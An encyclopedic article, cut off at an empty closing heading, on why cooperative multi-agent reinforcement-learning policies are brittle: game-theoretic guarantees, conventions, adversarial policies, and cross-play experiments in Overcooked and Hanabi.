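# Brittleness of Cooperative Reinforcement-Learning Policies, and Adversarial Attacks on Multi-Agent Policies

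## Policies, self-play, and cooperative and competitive games

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens (for example, one point for winning a game), but doesn't specify how to do the task. Multi-agent reinforcement learning applies the same method to several agents acting at once, as rivals, teammates or something in between.

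The best-known successes of multi-agent reinforcement learning come from self-play, in which an agent trains by playing copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers its use in Go, chess, poker and video games, where it found strategies stronger than those of human experts. Self-play can also train a team to cooperate, but its members may work well only with each other. A policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, is brittle if it performs well in its training conditions but much worse after a change that a competent agent would handle. Whether cooperative policies are more brittle than competitive ones depends partly on the mathematics of the two kinds of game and partly on which changes one considers.

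### Agents, policies and rewards

The usual model for a single agent is the Markov decision process. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. At each time step the agent observes the current state and takes an action. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, the environment moves to one of them, and the agent receives a reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

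A policy, written $\pi$, assigns a probability to each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now.

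Agents often can't see the full state. A poker player sees her own cards and the bets but not her opponents' cards, so her policy has to work from observations. A policy may also use the history of play. History hardly matters for an agent alone in a fixed, fully observable environment, but it matters a good deal when there are other players, because what a partner did thirty moves ago may be the only clue to what the partner will do next.

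### Games with two players

In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, pointed out that the single-agent model has room for other agents only as part of the scenery, with fixed behaviour. He proposed Markov games in its place. A two-player Markov game has a set of states $S$, two action sets $A_1$ and $A_2$, a transition function $T$ and one reward function per player:

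$$M=\langle S,\ (A_1, A_2),\ T,\ (R_1, R_2)\rangle$$

Both players act at each step, and $T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ when they choose actions $a_1$ and $a_2$. Games with alternating turns also fit this definition, since the player who is not moving can have a single action, "wait".

Each player's return now depends on both policies. Player 1's expected return is $J_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ when player 1 follows $\pi_1$ and the other player follows $\pi_2$. This return is not defined for $\pi_1$ alone, so a policy can only be scored with a partner or against an opponent. Most disputes about brittleness are about which partner or opponent to use.

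The reward functions determine the type of game. In a zero-sum game, such as Go or two-player poker, $R_1 = -R_2$ at every step, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, $R_1 = R_2$, so the players succeed or fail together. Many situations are neither. For example, two drivers at a junction both want to avoid a crash, but each would like to go first. Team games such as Capture the Flag combine the two types, with a shared reward within each team and opposed rewards between teams. This makes it hard to tell from a team's victories how well its members cooperate.

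A best response to a fixed policy $\pi_2$ is a policy for player 1 that earns the most possible against it, or with it:

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi_2)=\arg\max_{\pi_1} J_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

Suppose a game of rock-paper-scissors gives one point for a win and minus one for a loss, and the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then earns an average of a quarter of a point per round, rock earns nothing and scissors loses a quarter of a point. The best response is to always play paper, but an opponent who notices this can win every round by switching to scissors.

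In a zero-sum game, an opponent's best response determines a policy's exploitability, and minimax policies limit how well any opponent can do. Common-payoff games have a different difficulty, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) illustrate in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* with two agents who meet face to face and have to get past each other. They can pass perfectly well on either side, but only if both agents adopt the same solution. Such an arbitrary choice among equally good joint solutions is a convention. A policy that always keeps right is a best response to a partner who keeps right, but it collides with a partner who keeps left.

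### Self-play and populations

In the simplest form of self-play, a network with random initial weights repeatedly plays against its own latest version and updates its weights from the results. This can cycle without improving the policy. In rock-paper-scissors, if the current policy is "always rock", training moves it to "always paper", then to "always scissors", then back to "always rock". The common remedy is to keep old copies as opponents. In fictitious self-play, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the $i$-th policy trains against all $i-1$ earlier ones with equal probability. A prioritised version picks some opponents more often, for example those that the current policy has trouble beating.

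In cooperative self-play, the copies of the policy are teammates. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) define the objective as finding the joint policy that maximises $J(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$, with the same agents playing together in training and evaluation. The formula includes no other partners. If the game allows several conventions, the random starting weights may determine which one a team adopts, and the team earns no extra training reward for learning the others.

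Researchers therefore often train with a population of agents, though "population" can refer to several procedures. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of population-based training in which the program draws pairs of agents from the population, trains them together for a while and records their scores. It then replaces the worst agents with copies of the best, with small changes to training settings such as the learning rate. All the agents learn together on a shared reward, which pushes them to settle on one way of playing.

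Fictitious co-play, the method of Strouse and colleagues, removes that pressure by training in two stages. They first train 32 agents separately in self-play, each from a different random start, so that the agents can arrive at different conventions. They keep three snapshots of each agent: the untrained network, a version that earns about half the final reward, and the fully trained agent. They then freeze this pool and train a new agent as a best response to it. Because the frozen partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them, including the incompetent ones.

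*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) presents a more general scheme called policy-space response oracles. It begins with one random policy per player. In every round, each player trains an approximate best response to a weighted mixture of the other players' existing policies and adds it to the collection. The program then computes the payoffs of the new pairings and chooses new weights. Giving every earlier policy equal weight produces fictitious play. Putting all the weight on the most recent finished policy produces iterated best response, which cycles in rock-paper-scissors.

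### Treating the other player as part of the environment

All these methods need to compute a best response, and so does anyone who wants to attack a trained agent. The same simplification serves both. Suppose that player 2's policy $\pi_2$ is fixed. From player 1's side, the other player is then one more source of chance in the environment, like dice or weather, and the two-player game collapses into an ordinary Markov decision process with transition function

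$$T'(s' \mid s, a_1)=\sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\;T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$$

and with a reward averaged over $\pi_2$ in the same way. Any single-agent algorithm can now look for the best policy. The rock-paper-scissors opponent above has become a slot machine with three levers, and the learner only has to find the lever that pays.

Littman already used this as a test by freezing a trained "champion" and training a "challenger" to beat it. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea into an attack on deep reinforcement learning. The frozen agent is the victim, the agent trained to make it fail is the adversary, and the policy the adversary learns is an adversarial policy. The adversary doesn't need access to the victim's weights, because it can learn by playing against the victim many times and observing what it does. Gleave and colleagues justify freezing the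 victim on the grounds that engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop changing it. Carroll and colleagues apply the same reduction to cooperation. They build a model that imitates recorded human play into the environment and train an agent to work well with it.

The reduction has limits. If the other player is still learning, the environment changes during training, and many algorithms lose their convergence guarantees. If the other player's policy depends on the history of play, the problem is only partially observed, because the learner cannot see which kind of partner it has and must infer this from behaviour, as Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*. A win by an adversary proves that the victim has a weakness, but reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, so an adversary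 that trained too briefly may lose even when a weakness exists.

### Overcooked

Many of the cooperative experiments use a small game that Carroll and colleagues built as a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks move around a kitchen grid. They fetch onions from a dispenser and put three of them into a pot, where the soup cooks for 20 time steps. One cook then takes a dish, fills it from the pot and carries it to the serving counter. Each soup served earns 20 points, and both players receive the same reward. At every step a cook can move up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it, for example to pick up an onion or set it down. An episode lasts 400 steps, so a score of 200 means ten soups, or an average of one every 40 steps.

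There are five standard kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages each cook has a separate room, one closer to the serving counter and the other closer to the onions, and the pair does best if each cook does the jobs nearest to it. Coordination Ring is a circular corridor where the cooks block each other unless both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise. In Forced Coordination a counter divides the room, with the ingredients and dishes on one side and the pots and serving counter on the other, so neither cook can serve a soup alone. Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a central counter. A cook can carry onions all the way round, but passing them across the counter to the other cook is quicker.

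The setup varies somewhat between papers. Strouse and colleagues use tomatoes, run episodes of 540 steps, and report soups delivered instead of points. Most researchers also add small rewards during training for useful intermediate steps, because an agent acting randomly would almost never complete a soup. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which still uses the five kitchens and the 20-point soup, gives 3 points for putting an ingredient into a pot, 3 for picking up a plate and 5 for picking up a finished soup.

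In the original game, both cooks see the entire kitchen, so neither has information the other lacks. Gessler and colleagues designed a later version, OvercookedV2, so that the cooks see only their surroundings and, in some kitchens, only one can find out which recipe to make.

### Three meanings of "brittle"

An agent can fail even with a partner who is trying to cooperate. The partner may be a person or, in what researchers call cross-play, an agent from a separate training run. Gessler and colleagues distinguish two causes of failure that have similar effects on the score. The partners may follow incompatible conventions, as when one cook circles clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Or their strategies may be compatible, but a small difference in timing or route leads to a state that the agent never met in training and can't handle. Knott and colleagues add partners who behave oddly,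 such as a player who has left the keyboard, in which case a competent cook would notice and take over the work.

A different kind of failure occurs against an opponent trained to exploit the agent. The opponent has searched, perhaps through millions of games, for whatever makes this particular victim lose, using only moves that the rules allow. Gleave and colleagues compare it to a pedestrian near a self-driving car, who can step into the camera's view but cannot rewrite the pixels. This test suits zero-sum games, where making the victim lose is the same goal as playing well, but it works poorly in cooperative games. As Knott and colleagues observe, an adversary in Overcooked could stand in front of the serving counter, and the score would be zero however good the other cook was. The adversary would be sabotaging its own team, and we would learn nothing about the victim. An adversarial test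 of a cooperative agent therefore has to restrict the partner somehow, and the choice of restriction largely determines what the test measures.

Tampering attacks interfere with the system's own observations or members. In the standard form, an attacker adds a small disturbance $\delta$ to what an agent observes, so that the policy acts on $o+\delta$ instead of the true observation $o$, with the size of the disturbance limited by $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon$. This works even on a single agent acting alone. In a team, the attacker may reach only some of the members. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disturbs the observations of a limited number of randomly chosen agents, as a stand-in for sensor errors. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) objects that altering observations, with full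 knowledge of the victims' networks, can be impractical in the real world. Other attacks take over a teammate and choose its actions, but then part of any fall in the team's score comes simply from losing that teammate's work.

Robustness in one of these senses does not imply robustness in another. A poker policy that no opponent can beat on average has no protection against someone who alters the cards it sees, and a cooking-game policy that works well with every honest partner may still fail when a sensor is slightly faulty. The experiments in the sections below test different kinds of robustness, so comparing a cooking-game policy that fails with an unfamiliar partner to a Go program that loses to an adversary trained to beat it means comparing two tests as much as two kinds of policy.

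## What game theory guarantees in each kind of game

A pair of policies is an equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing alone. Self-play training aims at such pairs because it keeps adjusting a policy as long as some change improves its results. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) proved that every finite game, whether competitive or cooperative, has at least one equilibrium if the players may choose at random. If one player keeps to her equilibrium policy and the other does something else, the effect on her depends on the kind of game.

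Write $U(\pi,\sigma)$ for the first player's expected return when she follows policy $\pi$ and the other player follows $\sigma$, and let $(\pi^*,\sigma^*)$ be an equilibrium. In a zero-sum game the opponent wants $U$ to be as low as possible. Since $\sigma^*$ is his best response, no other policy of his can push it lower:

$$U(\pi^*,\sigma)\ \ge\ U(\pi^*,\sigma^*)\quad\text{for every }\sigma$$

In a common-payoff game the partner wants $U$ to be as high as possible, and the same definition turns the inequality round:

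$$U(\pi^*,\sigma)\ \le\ U(\pi^*,\sigma^*)\quad\text{for every }\sigma$$

If a player in a competitive game is playing its equilibrium strategy, an unfamiliar opponent can raise its score or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. The reverse holds for an equilibrium player in a cooperative game, whose score can't rise with an unfamiliar partner and may fall. Most of the theoretical case for calling cooperative policies brittle rests on these two results.

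### The minimax guarantee

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a single number $v$, its value, with

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}U(\pi,\sigma)\;=\;v\;=\;\min_{\sigma}\max_{\pi}U(\pi,\sigma)$$

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee herself, even against an opponent who knows her policy. The right side is the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold her. Etessami (2026), in *Algorithmic Game Theory and Applications*, derives this minimax theorem from Nash's later result. If any equilibrium $(\pi^*, \sigma^*)$ has payoff $v$, then by the first inequality above, $\pi^*$ earns at least $v$ against every opponent, so the left side is at least $v$. Since $\pi^*$ is a best response to $\sigma^*$, no policy earns more than $v$ against $\sigma^*$, so the right side is at most $v$. The left side cannot exceed the right, because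 a player cannot guarantee herself more than her opponent can hold her to, so both sides equal $v$.

Matching pennies is about the smallest game that shows this. Two players simultaneously show heads or tails. The first player wins a point if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. If she shows heads with probability $p$, she averages $2p-1$ against an opponent who always shows heads and $1-2p$ against one who always shows tails. Her worst case is $-|2p-1|$, which is highest at $p=\tfrac12$, where it is 0. A player who tosses a fair coin averages zero against any opponent, even one who knows her strategy.

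In matching pennies, the player does have to toss the coin. *Zero Sum Games* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) uses this game to show that the two sides of the minimax equation are unequal without randomness, since a player who must pick one side of the coin can guarantee only −1. For every deterministic policy in this game, some opponent beats it every time. Chess and Go don't have this problem, because the players take turns and nothing is hidden.

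Zero-sum equilibria are also interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which one a training run finds. If $(\pi,\sigma)$ and $(\pi',\sigma')$ are both equilibria, then so are $(\pi,\sigma')$ and $(\pi',\sigma)$. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, but it has many if each player may also choose which hand to show the coin with, with no effect on the payoff. One training run might then produce players who always use the left hand for heads, and another run players who always use the right. If the first player from one run plays the second player from the other, the average payoff is still zero. The general reason is in Osborne and Rubinstein's notes. The policy $\pi$ earns at least $v$ against anyone, and $\sigma'$ concedes at most $v$ to anyone, so together they produce exactly $v$, and neither player can improve on it.

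An equilibrium policy protects a player from loss, but it may win much less than a policy that exploits the opponent's mistakes. Etessami asks his students whether they would play the minimax strategy if they were convinced that their opponent was an idiot. Against an opponent who always shows heads, the coin-tosser still averages zero, although she could have won every round.

### Conventions

Now suppose both players want to match, and each picks one of $n$ levers instead of a side of a coin. Both earn 1 if they pick the same lever and 0 otherwise. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses this game with ten levers to study partners who meet for the first time. Both players pulling lever $k$ is an equilibrium for every $k$, so each lever is a possible convention.

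An agent trained in self-play settles on one of $n$ levers and scores 1 with its copy every time. If two separate runs settle on levers at random, they choose the same one with probability $1/n$, so the pair averages $1/n$, or 0.1 with ten levers. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a case with $n=2$, in which robots learn in self-play to swerve left or right to avoid each other, and pairs from independent training runs crash half the time.

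The figure $1/n$ depends on the runs having no common bias. If each run settles on lever $k$ with probability $p_k$, two runs match with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, which is lowest when all levers are equally likely. With two levers, if training picks one of them 90% of the time, 82% of pairings match. How badly real agents from separate runs do together depends on how many conventions the task has and how strongly the environment or the learning algorithm favours one of them, so the theory doesn't predict it.

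Nash's paper includes a version of the two-convention case with a harsher penalty, in which each player earns 1 if they match and −10 if they don't. Nash lists three equilibria, the two matches and one in which both players choose at random, and labels the game "unsolvable" because its equilibria are not interchangeable. Two agents that each scored a perfect 1 in self-play training, but settled on their conventions at random, would average $\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(-10)=-4.5$ when paired.

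A player in such a game can still guarantee that she matches any partner with probability $1/n$ by choosing a lever at random each time, and no policy has a better worst case. But that guarantee is far below the 1 that she would score with a partner who shared her convention, so she has to choose between a good score with familiar partners and a poor score with everyone. A player in a zero-sum game doesn't face this choice, because the guaranteed amount and the equilibrium payoff are the same number $v$.

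Sometimes the structure of the game lets strangers coordinate. Hu and colleagues change one of the ten levers so that its reward is only 0.9. Two strangers who pick at random among the other nine average $1/9$, about 0.11. The worse lever is the only one both can single out without having talked, and if both reason this way they get 0.9. Self-play would never settle on it, because any of the other levers gives a higher reward in training.

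*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models find this kind of exit. In its game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can freely switch a light on or off as a signal. Her partner Bob then guesses the animal, and the pair scores +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good conventions, so players who each pick one at random average zero. Alice can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall, which lets Bob see the animal and guarantees the pair a net 5 points.

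Pairs of different models scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean cat, which worked with a copy of itself, but GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that a light naturally means dog. Gemini wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either convention, but it signalled anyway. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe policy, so the low scores weren't due to a lack of general ability. When the researchers gave all the models the same written principles for coordinating with strangers, they consistently took the safe score of 5.

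### What a mistake by the other player costs

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the contrast between the two kinds of game with a pair of small decision trees, in which an AI agent moves left or right and a human then does the same. In the competitive tree, the human wants the agent's payoff to be low. The agent works out the human's best reply to each of its moves and goes right, expecting the human to go left and leave it with 3. The human mistakenly goes right too, and the agent gets 7.

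In the cooperative tree, both players want the payoff to be high. The agent goes left, expecting the human to go right next and give them both the best payoff, 8. The human mistakenly goes left, and both get 1, the worst payoff in the tree. The agent expected perfect play in both games, but the human's error raised its payoff by 4 points in the competitive game and lowered it by 7 in the cooperative one. Carroll and colleagues used this to explain why self-play agents could beat human experts without ever having played a human, and then tested the cooperative half of the argument with people.

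Balachander, Guha and Raskin (2020), in *Fragility and Robustness in Mean-payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games*, prove a similar result for a class of games that never end. Two players move a token along the edges of a graph. Each edge carries one payoff for each player, and a player's score is the long-run average of her payoffs. The leader announces her strategy first, and the follower then replies in his own interest. The proof allows both for a follower who may reply less than perfectly and for payoffs that may differ slightly from those the leader planned with, even when the two occur together.

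In a zero-sum game, neither small payoff errors nor imperfect replies do much harm. A strategy with a worst-case value of $c$ still earns more than $c-\delta$ when every payoff is off by less than $\delta$, however the follower replies. This is because the worst case already covers every possible reply, and lowering the payoff on every edge by at most $\delta$ lowers the average payoff by at most $\delta$.

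Without the zero-sum condition, the loss has no such limit. In one example, the leader can choose a branch that gives her 8 or a branch where the follower's choice gives her either 10 or 0. The follower mildly prefers the option that gives her 10, but a change of no more than 0.6 in the payoffs reverses his preference and leaves her with 0. Balachander and colleagues also show that, for any given amount, there is a game in which a slightly imperfect reply reduces the leader's payoff by more than that amount. Their remedy is to plan for every reply that is nearly best for the follower, which in the example means taking the safe 8.

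The examples rely on a follower whose interests differ from the leader's, so a choice that barely affects his payoff can greatly reduce hers. This can't happen in a common-payoff game, because a reply that lowers his payoff by at most $\epsilon$ lowers hers by the same amount. A partner who knows what the agent will do and responds almost optimally is therefore harmless. The damage in the lever game comes from a partner who doesn't know what the agent will do and chooses a response that would work well with some other agent. If they pull the wrong lever, they lose the whole reward.

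### Exploitability and regret

To compare policies we need to put numbers on these failures. In a zero-sum game the usual measure is exploitability, the distance between the game's value and what the policy earns against its worst opponent:

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi)=v-\min_{\sigma}U(\pi,\sigma)$$

A policy's exploitability is zero if it is an equilibrium policy and positive if it guarantees less than the game's value $v$. In matching pennies, a player who shows heads 60% of the time loses an average of 0.2 points a round to an opponent who always shows tails, so her exploitability is 0.2. A player who always shows heads has an exploitability of 1.

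In a large game nobody can compute the minimum exactly, so any opponent that researchers find gives only a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. They often don't know $v$ either, but when the players take each side equally often, neither can have an advantage by symmetry, so $v$ corresponds to scoring half the points. An opponent that reliably scores more than half the points against a Go program therefore shows that the program is exploitable, even though nobody has solved Go.

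Testing a policy against its worst possible partner tells us almost nothing in a common-payoff game. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game in which each player chooses H, T or S. Both players get 1 if they match on H or T, and 0 if one chooses H and the other T. If either player chooses S, both get −1 and the game ends. A partner who always chooses S therefore gives every policy a score of −1, so the test can't distinguish a highly adaptable teammate from one that chooses at random.

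Regret avoids this by asking how much better some other policy would have done with the same partner:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\sigma)=\max_{\pi'}U(\pi',\sigma)-U(\pi,\sigma)$$

Every policy scores −1 with a partner who always chooses S, so regret is zero and this partner does not affect the comparison. With a partner who always chooses H, an agent that keeps choosing T earns 0 a round when it could have earned 1, so its regret is 1 per round.

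Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, trained agents on both criteria. One test was a three-round prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who cooperate get 4 each per round, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets nothing. One of the training partners always defected, so an agent could score at most 3 against it, by defecting every round. The agent trained to maximise its worst score learned to do this. It had the best worst-case score, 3.00, but its largest regret was 9.00, compared with 5.50 for an agent that acted at random, because it had not learned how to play with a partner who was willing to cooperate. The agent trained on regret had a lower worst score, 2.26, but its largest regret was only 3.79.

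The other approach is to keep the worst-case score and restrict the partners. Villin and colleagues propose excluding any partner with whom all policies score the same. That rules out the pure saboteur, but their prisoner's dilemma suggests that it isn't enough. The constant defector is still allowed, because defecting against it scores 3 and cooperating scores 0, and it still dominated the training. The worst-case criterion worked much better in their cooking game, where the partners were ten trained cooks. With its worst combination of new partners, the agent trained this way scored 66.0, compared with 33.6 for one trained on all the partners equally and 6.7 for a self-play agent.

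Wang and colleagues use a stricter condition, admitting only partners that reach some minimum score $K$ with their own best response. A partner can meet this condition and still raise the tested agent's regret by working well with that best response but wrecking the task whenever play strays from the positions the two reach together. When Wang and colleagues generate training partners, they therefore also reward them for staying competent in the positions they reach with the learning agent, meaning that some teammate could still score well with them from there.

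Neither measure removes the convention problem. In a single round of the lever game, any policy has a regret of at least $1-1/n$ with some partner. Wang and colleagues describe a game in which two agents must each fetch a different one of two objects. Any policy there has positive regret with a partner who always takes the first object or with one who always takes the second. A perfect score with every competent partner is often impossible, so a nonzero worst-case regret does not prove that a policy is badly designed.

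Repeating the lever game helps agents coordinate. If they play 100 rounds and an agent can see which lever its partner pulled last, it can copy a partner that always pulls the same lever and lose at most the first round. But if both agents copy each other and start on different levers, they will swap levers every round and never match, so they still need a convention for who adapts to whom.

Competitive agents can also look worse when measured by regret. In matching pennies, a player who tosses a coin has an exploitability of zero but a regret of 1 against an opponent who always shows heads. A researcher who judged competitive agents by their worst case and cooperative agents by their regret would test the first group for safety and the second for adaptability.

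### Where the guarantee stops

The minimax guarantee covers exact equilibrium policies, and a trained network at best approximates one. Hu and colleagues write that self-play finds an equilibrium "if it converges". The network has also practised mainly in positions that its own copies reach. In Carroll and colleagues' competitive tree, the game ends when the human makes a mistake, and the agent receives its payoff of 7. But in a long game, a mistake or a deliberately strange move can lead to a position that the agent has never seen, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will play well there. Superhuman Go programs fell well short of the guarantee.

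Convergence is difficult in non-transitive games, where A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. In rock-paper-scissors, the standard example, self-play can fall into a cycle in which every new policy beats the one before it. An engineer who measured progress by testing each policy against the previous version would see a 100% win rate at every step, although exploitability would stay at 1. The agent's score against itself would not help either, because any policy draws on average with its own copy. The average of the three policies over a full cycle is the equilibrium, which plays each move one third of the time, even though each policy is poor by itself.

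Cooperative self-play converges more reliably. If two partners take turns switching to a best response, each switch raises their shared score or leaves it unchanged, so they can't cycle in this way. Hu and colleagues note, however, that they may get stuck on a mediocre equilibrium. Cooperative training can thus be easier to finish than competitive training but produce a policy that is less safe to pair with an unfamiliar partner.

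The guarantee also requires exactly two players. If the two-convention game gains a third player who makes no choices and loses whatever the other two earn, the three payoffs sum to zero. But the first two players still have the same coordination problem, and their equilibria are still not interchangeable. A contest between two teams is a two-player zero-sum game only if each team acts as a single player. Within a team, a newcomer who follows different conventions can lower the team's score, just as in other cooperative games.

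In some games between the zero-sum and common-payoff extremes, the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) give an example with two options, B and S, in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. If both players choose B, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. A company that trains its agent to maximise the total payoff will teach it B, which yields 5 instead of 4. A company that cares most about the worse-off player will teach its agent S, which gives that player 2 instead of 1. Both rules are defensible, but if these two agents play each other, they choose different options and get nothing.

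In the lever game, the designers don't care which lever they agree on, so they can easily agree in advance. Here, each has a reason to hold out. Stastny and colleagues let agents switch between several notions of fairness, which increased cooperation, but a trade-off remained. An agent that accepts whatever its partner proposes will cooperate with almost anyone, but a partner can exploit this by insisting on the terms that suit it best. An agent that holds firm is harder to exploit, but it gets zero when its partner is equally firm and has a different idea of fairness.

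## Experiments that pair agents trained separately

Researchers train the same kind of agent several times, then pair agents from different runs to find out how often the runs arrive at compatible conventions in games larger than the lever game.

### The cross-play matrix

The training runs usually differ only in the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the later chance events of training. Run $i$ produces a policy $\pi_i$ for the first player's seat and a policy $\sigma_i$ for the second's. The researchers play every first-seat policy with every second-seat policy and put the average scores in a table, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

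$$M_{ij}=U(\pi_i,\sigma_j)$$

Entries on the diagonal are scores for policies that trained together, and the rest are scores for policies that trained separately. Ten runs give 10 entries on the diagonal and 90 off it. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average cross-play score from the average self-play score and treats a large gap as a sign that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions.

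Ten agents that never learned the task would have no gap between their self-play and cross-play scores, so Wolski and colleagues discard agents with low self-play scores before comparing the rest. The 90 cross-play scores are far from independent, because a single bad run affects 18 of them.

In 2017 Lanctot and colleagues used such tables to measure what they called joint policy correlation. They express the gap as the share of reward that a pair loses when its members come from different runs:

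$$R_-=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}$$

Here $\bar D$ is the average of the diagonal entries and $\bar O$ is the average of the other entries. The agents moved around a grid and saw only the area near them. In laser tag, an agent earned a point for hitting the other twice with a beam. On the smallest map, agents that had trained together earned 30.44 points between them and mixed pairs earned 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On the largest map, agents that had trained together earned 20.15 points and mixed pairs earned 5.71, a loss of 71.7%.

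In laser tag, however, each agent scores by shooting the other, so the game doesn't have a common payoff. The table adds up both scores, so a low entry means that two separately trained agents tagged each other less often. The only game with a shared reward was pathfind, in which both agents got a point once both had reached their destinations. Mixed pairs lost only 2.2% there, so a shared reward is evidently not enough to make agents brittle. Lanctot and colleagues say the loss was small because the agents in pathfind didn't need to coordinate.

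In *Who Needs to Know?*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023) work out exactly what an agent needs to know about its partner. They call two partner policies equivalent when both have the same best responses. A driver needs to know which side of the road other people use, because it changes what she should do, but she doesn't need to know where they are going. If all the partners that training can produce are equivalent, a best response to one of them is a best response to all. Pathfind seems to be close to this case, and the card game Hanabi is far from it.

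Lanctot and colleagues also tried to reduce the loss from pairing separately trained agents. They used a parallel version of their policy-space response oracles, in which each agent trains against a mixture of policies from ten levels of training. On the largest laser-tag map, this reduced the loss from 71.7% to 15.0%, while the score of agents that had trained together fell only from 20.15 to 18.72.

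### Hanabi and other-play

In Hanabi, two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order of rank from 1 to 5. A perfect score is 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited number of hints to point out all the cards of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game, and *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) scores such a game as zero.

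Self-play agents invent codes for their hints because a team that uses hints only for their literal meaning wastes most of them. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), the hint "blue" means that the partner should play the leftmost card. A partner who doesn't know the code learns only which cards are blue.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but 2.52 when paired with agents from other training runs. In one such pair, one agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

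Their remedy, other-play, uses the symmetries of the game. A symmetry is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping red and blue throughout Hanabi is one, and the five colours allow 120 such rearrangements. Ranks don't work this way, because a 1 has to come before a 2. If $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, other-play looks for

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\ J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

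where $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after a random relabelling. In practice, the program shuffles the colours separately for each player at the start of every training game. An agent that hints "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card" now has a partner who sees that hint as red in one game and green in the next, so the code earns nothing and training drops it. Hu and colleagues prove that a policy's score under this objective equals its score when each player independently applies a random relabelling, which is the situation of two strangers who have each picked their labels arbitrarily. In the lever game with one lever worth 0.9, other-play agents all learn to pull that lever.

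In Hanabi, other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged. Training the network to also predict whether each of its cards was playable or safe to discard raised the cross-play score to 17.65 without other-play. Combining the two methods raised it to 22.07.

Other-play needs a list of the symmetries in advance, and it can't remove a convention that treats all the labels alike. One of the other-play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that stays the same however the colours are relabelled. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the method to relabellings that preserve the scores of good self-play policies but need not leave the whole game unchanged. It reports good cross-play in Hanabi with only 11 such relabellings.

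The figure of 2.52 depends partly on the experimental design. The 12 agents had four different network designs, with three seeds each, so many of the mixed pairs differed in more than their seed. Hu and colleagues also tested a published self-play agent with partners that differed from it only in seed, and it averaged 20.99, compared with 23.99 in self-play. They had picked that agent for its good cross-play, so its score probably overstates how well self-play agents work with separately trained partners. Still, the two results show that the gap between self-play and cross-play scores can vary widely within the same game.

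### How much depends on the training settings

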